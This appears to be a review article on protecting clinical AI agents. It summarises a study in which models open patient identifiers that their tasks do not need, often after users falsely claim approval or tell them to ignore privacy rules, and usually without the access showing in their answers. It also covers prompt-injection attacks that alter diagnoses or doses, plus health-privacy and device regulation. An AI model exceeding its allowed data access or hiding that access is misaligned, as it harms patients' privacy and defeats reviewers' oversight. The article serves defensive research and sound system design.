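The study covers one application and five inexpensive models, and most of its data-field attacks used the same patient visit. Kearns wrote the attacks and the detector's phrases and scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced each report. Kearns grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results and calls that analysis exploratory. Nobody adapted the attacks to the finished defences, so an attacker who did might get more of them through. Kearns works for AuraQ, a partner of the company behind the study's software platform, but reports that AuraQ had no role in the research.

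### Agents that open records they don't need

Kearns counted a disclosure when the information appeared in the output. An agent can also open confidential data and leave it out of its answer, so a reviewer sees no sign of the access. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The researchers gave five models a tool that returned patients' names, addresses, insurance numbers and other identifiers, along with separate tools for clinical information and laboratory results. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed no identifiers, and the answer to each of the other four was an identifier. Each of the 100 synthetic patients had unique false identifiers, which software could search for in the final answers. The researchers ran 374,000 trials in total.

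The rules in the system prompt varied across trials, from none to a formal hospital policy restricting the identifier tool. In some trials the user just asked the question, while in others they claimed to be a senior auditor, told the model to ignore privacy rules, or claimed that someone had already approved every tool call.

DeepSeek V4 Pro opened identifiers in 24.4% of trials where the task didn't need them, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. These averages exclude trials where the system prompt instructed the model to gather everything. Under the strictest policy, these rates fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 did so in about 0.5% of trials with no rule in the system prompt, and in none with one.

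False claims of approval had the largest effect. The first three models opened unneeded identifiers in 43–76% of trials with such a claim, compared with 0.3–1.3% when the user simply asked the question. These figures again exclude the gather-everything trials. Under the strictest policy, 48–93% of the unnecessary calls left no detectable identifier in the answer, so a reviewer checking only the answers would have missed them. Lee and colleagues found no clear sign that opening the identifiers made the answers more complete.

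They then added a check before each call. DeepSeek V4 Pro had made 5,188 requests for identifiers under the strictest policy, and they compared three ways of deciding which of these to allow.

| Who decides | Unneeded calls allowed, of 1,356 | Needed calls blocked, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

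These results are a best case. Both models received the definition of a necessary call that the researchers had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule used the labels, so it couldn't make a mistake. In practice, someone has to classify the task correctly first. When the application's interface determines the task, as when a clinician clicks a button to summarise a letter, a fixed rule is better because no wording can change its result.

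The study did not test prompt injection. The pressure to open identifiers came from the system prompt or the user's request, never from text the agent read while working. Lee and colleagues also didn't examine what agents do after the software refuses a call. A model that accepts a user's false claim of approval might also accept one in a referral letter, but that would need a separate test. Unneeded access still matters to injection because once the identifiers are in the model's input, an attacker can use a later injection to request them without another call to the identifier tool.

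The tools also separated identifiers from clinical data more cleanly than real records do. Free-text notes often contain names, so an agent allowed to read only clinical notes may still learn who the patient is.

### Protecting the conclusion itself

Policy files and data access checks can't verify that a diagnosis is true. Tallam describes a similar limit in his own architecture, which controls what an agent may do, "not what the model is induced to say". A hospital therefore needs a way to check the diagnosis without relying on the model that wrote it.

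Kearns proposes one for results that come from a measurement or a conventional program. In the tested redesign, Covid-Net's estimate reached the report through the document agent, so injected text could change it on the way. The application could instead carry the number itself:

1. Covid-Net returns a probability of 91%, and the application stores it where no agent can change it.
2. The document agent writes the report.
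3. The application puts the stored 91% in the report's probability field, replacing whatever the agent wrote there.
4. The application compares any statement about the result in the agent's text with the stored value. If the text describes the patient as negative, the application holds the report for review.

A planted note could still mislead the document agent, but the disagreement would now be visible. Kearns has not tested this. The comparison in the last step is simple if the agent has to choose from a few fixed conclusions. If it can write freely, the application may need another language model to interpret the text, and an attacker could try to fool that model too.

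The stored value also has to come from a source the attacker can't change. Covid-Net can't follow a written instruction, but someone who replaces the X-ray can still change its result. Copying the number directly also copies any classifier mistake. Kearns would handle the diagnoses attached to similar X-rays the same way. In the knowledge-base attacks, however, the attacker could write to those X-ray records. If that access includes the diagnosis labels, the attacker could change a label, and the application would copy it into the report.

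The hospital assistant could use the same idea for doses and allergies. If a planted line changes 5 mg to 50 mg in a draft, ordinary software can compare the draft with the patient's current prescription and a table of maximum doses. It can also check the drug against the coded allergies in the record. These checks would catch an impossible or inconsistent dose, but a plausible wrong dose in a new prescription might pass.

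Omissions are harder to detect. Software can flag any coded diagnosis in a patient's record that the summary leaves out, but not a symptom that appears only in the free text of the referral letter. Sakib and colleagues' defence, which tests the judgements in a record against its findings, can work on free text, but it relies on a model.

Goh and colleagues would require a clinician's approval before a discharge assistant updates the medication list or places a referral, but they offer no test data. Approval helps only if the clinician checks the source as well as the summary, which the physicians in Hauke and colleagues' study apparently didn't do.

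For a high-risk conclusion, the clinician could look at the source before seeing the model's answer. A radiologist who has already read the X-ray can more easily notice that the report contradicts it. This uses up some of the time the assistant was meant to save, and people who approve many requests become less careful. A hospital would therefore have to reserve it for conclusions that could seriously change a patient's treatment.

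### What health-sector rules require

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, already requires much of the access control described here. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to allow only authorized people and software programs to access electronic patient data. Hospitals must also protect the data from improper alteration and record activity in the systems that hold it. An agent is a software program, so a hospital should give each agent its own access rights and log its calls.

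The minimum-necessary standard in HIPAA's Privacy Rule generally limits the use and disclosure of patient data to what a purpose requires. Lee, Banerjee and Lee point out that the standard exempts treatment and that hospitals apply it through staff roles rather than by reviewing each request. It may therefore not cover an assistant that helps a clinician treat a patient, though it would cover one that prepares bills. A hospital can choose to impose a stricter rule on its agents by checking whether each tool call is necessary.

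The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026. They take effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals must comply by 19 July. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, HHS had proposed exempting some disclosures that help coordinate care from the minimum-necessary standard, but public comments persuaded it that this would erode confidence in the privacy of health information. The standard therefore appears to still apply to those disclosures. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* reports that the new rule also requires hospitals to send records to health apps that patients choose. The hospital's own permissions no longer protect a record once it reaches such an app.

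A larger revision of the Security Rule, proposed in 2025, is still pending. It would require multi-factor authentication, a technology inventory, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The annual penetration test would be a good time to test for prompt injection. The existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime, the law firm Clark Hill notes in *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*.

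The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Software that diagnoses Covid-19 from an X-ray probably counts, while an assistant that only files letters may not. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February, recommends that manufacturers model the threats to a device, test its security and describe its security architecture. The recommended controls include authorisation, data integrity and event logging. The guidance also takes into account the hospital network and other connected systems, because a weakness in any of them can make a device unsafe. It isn't binding, but some of the requirements it explains are set by law, including the duty of makers of certain connected devices to list their software components.

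The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to covering a manipulated diagnosis. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Article 15 requires such systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or outputs and, where appropriate, to include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a planted note that changes a diagnosis fits its description. Other articles require automatic logs and oversight by people who are able to understand the risk of automation bias. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.
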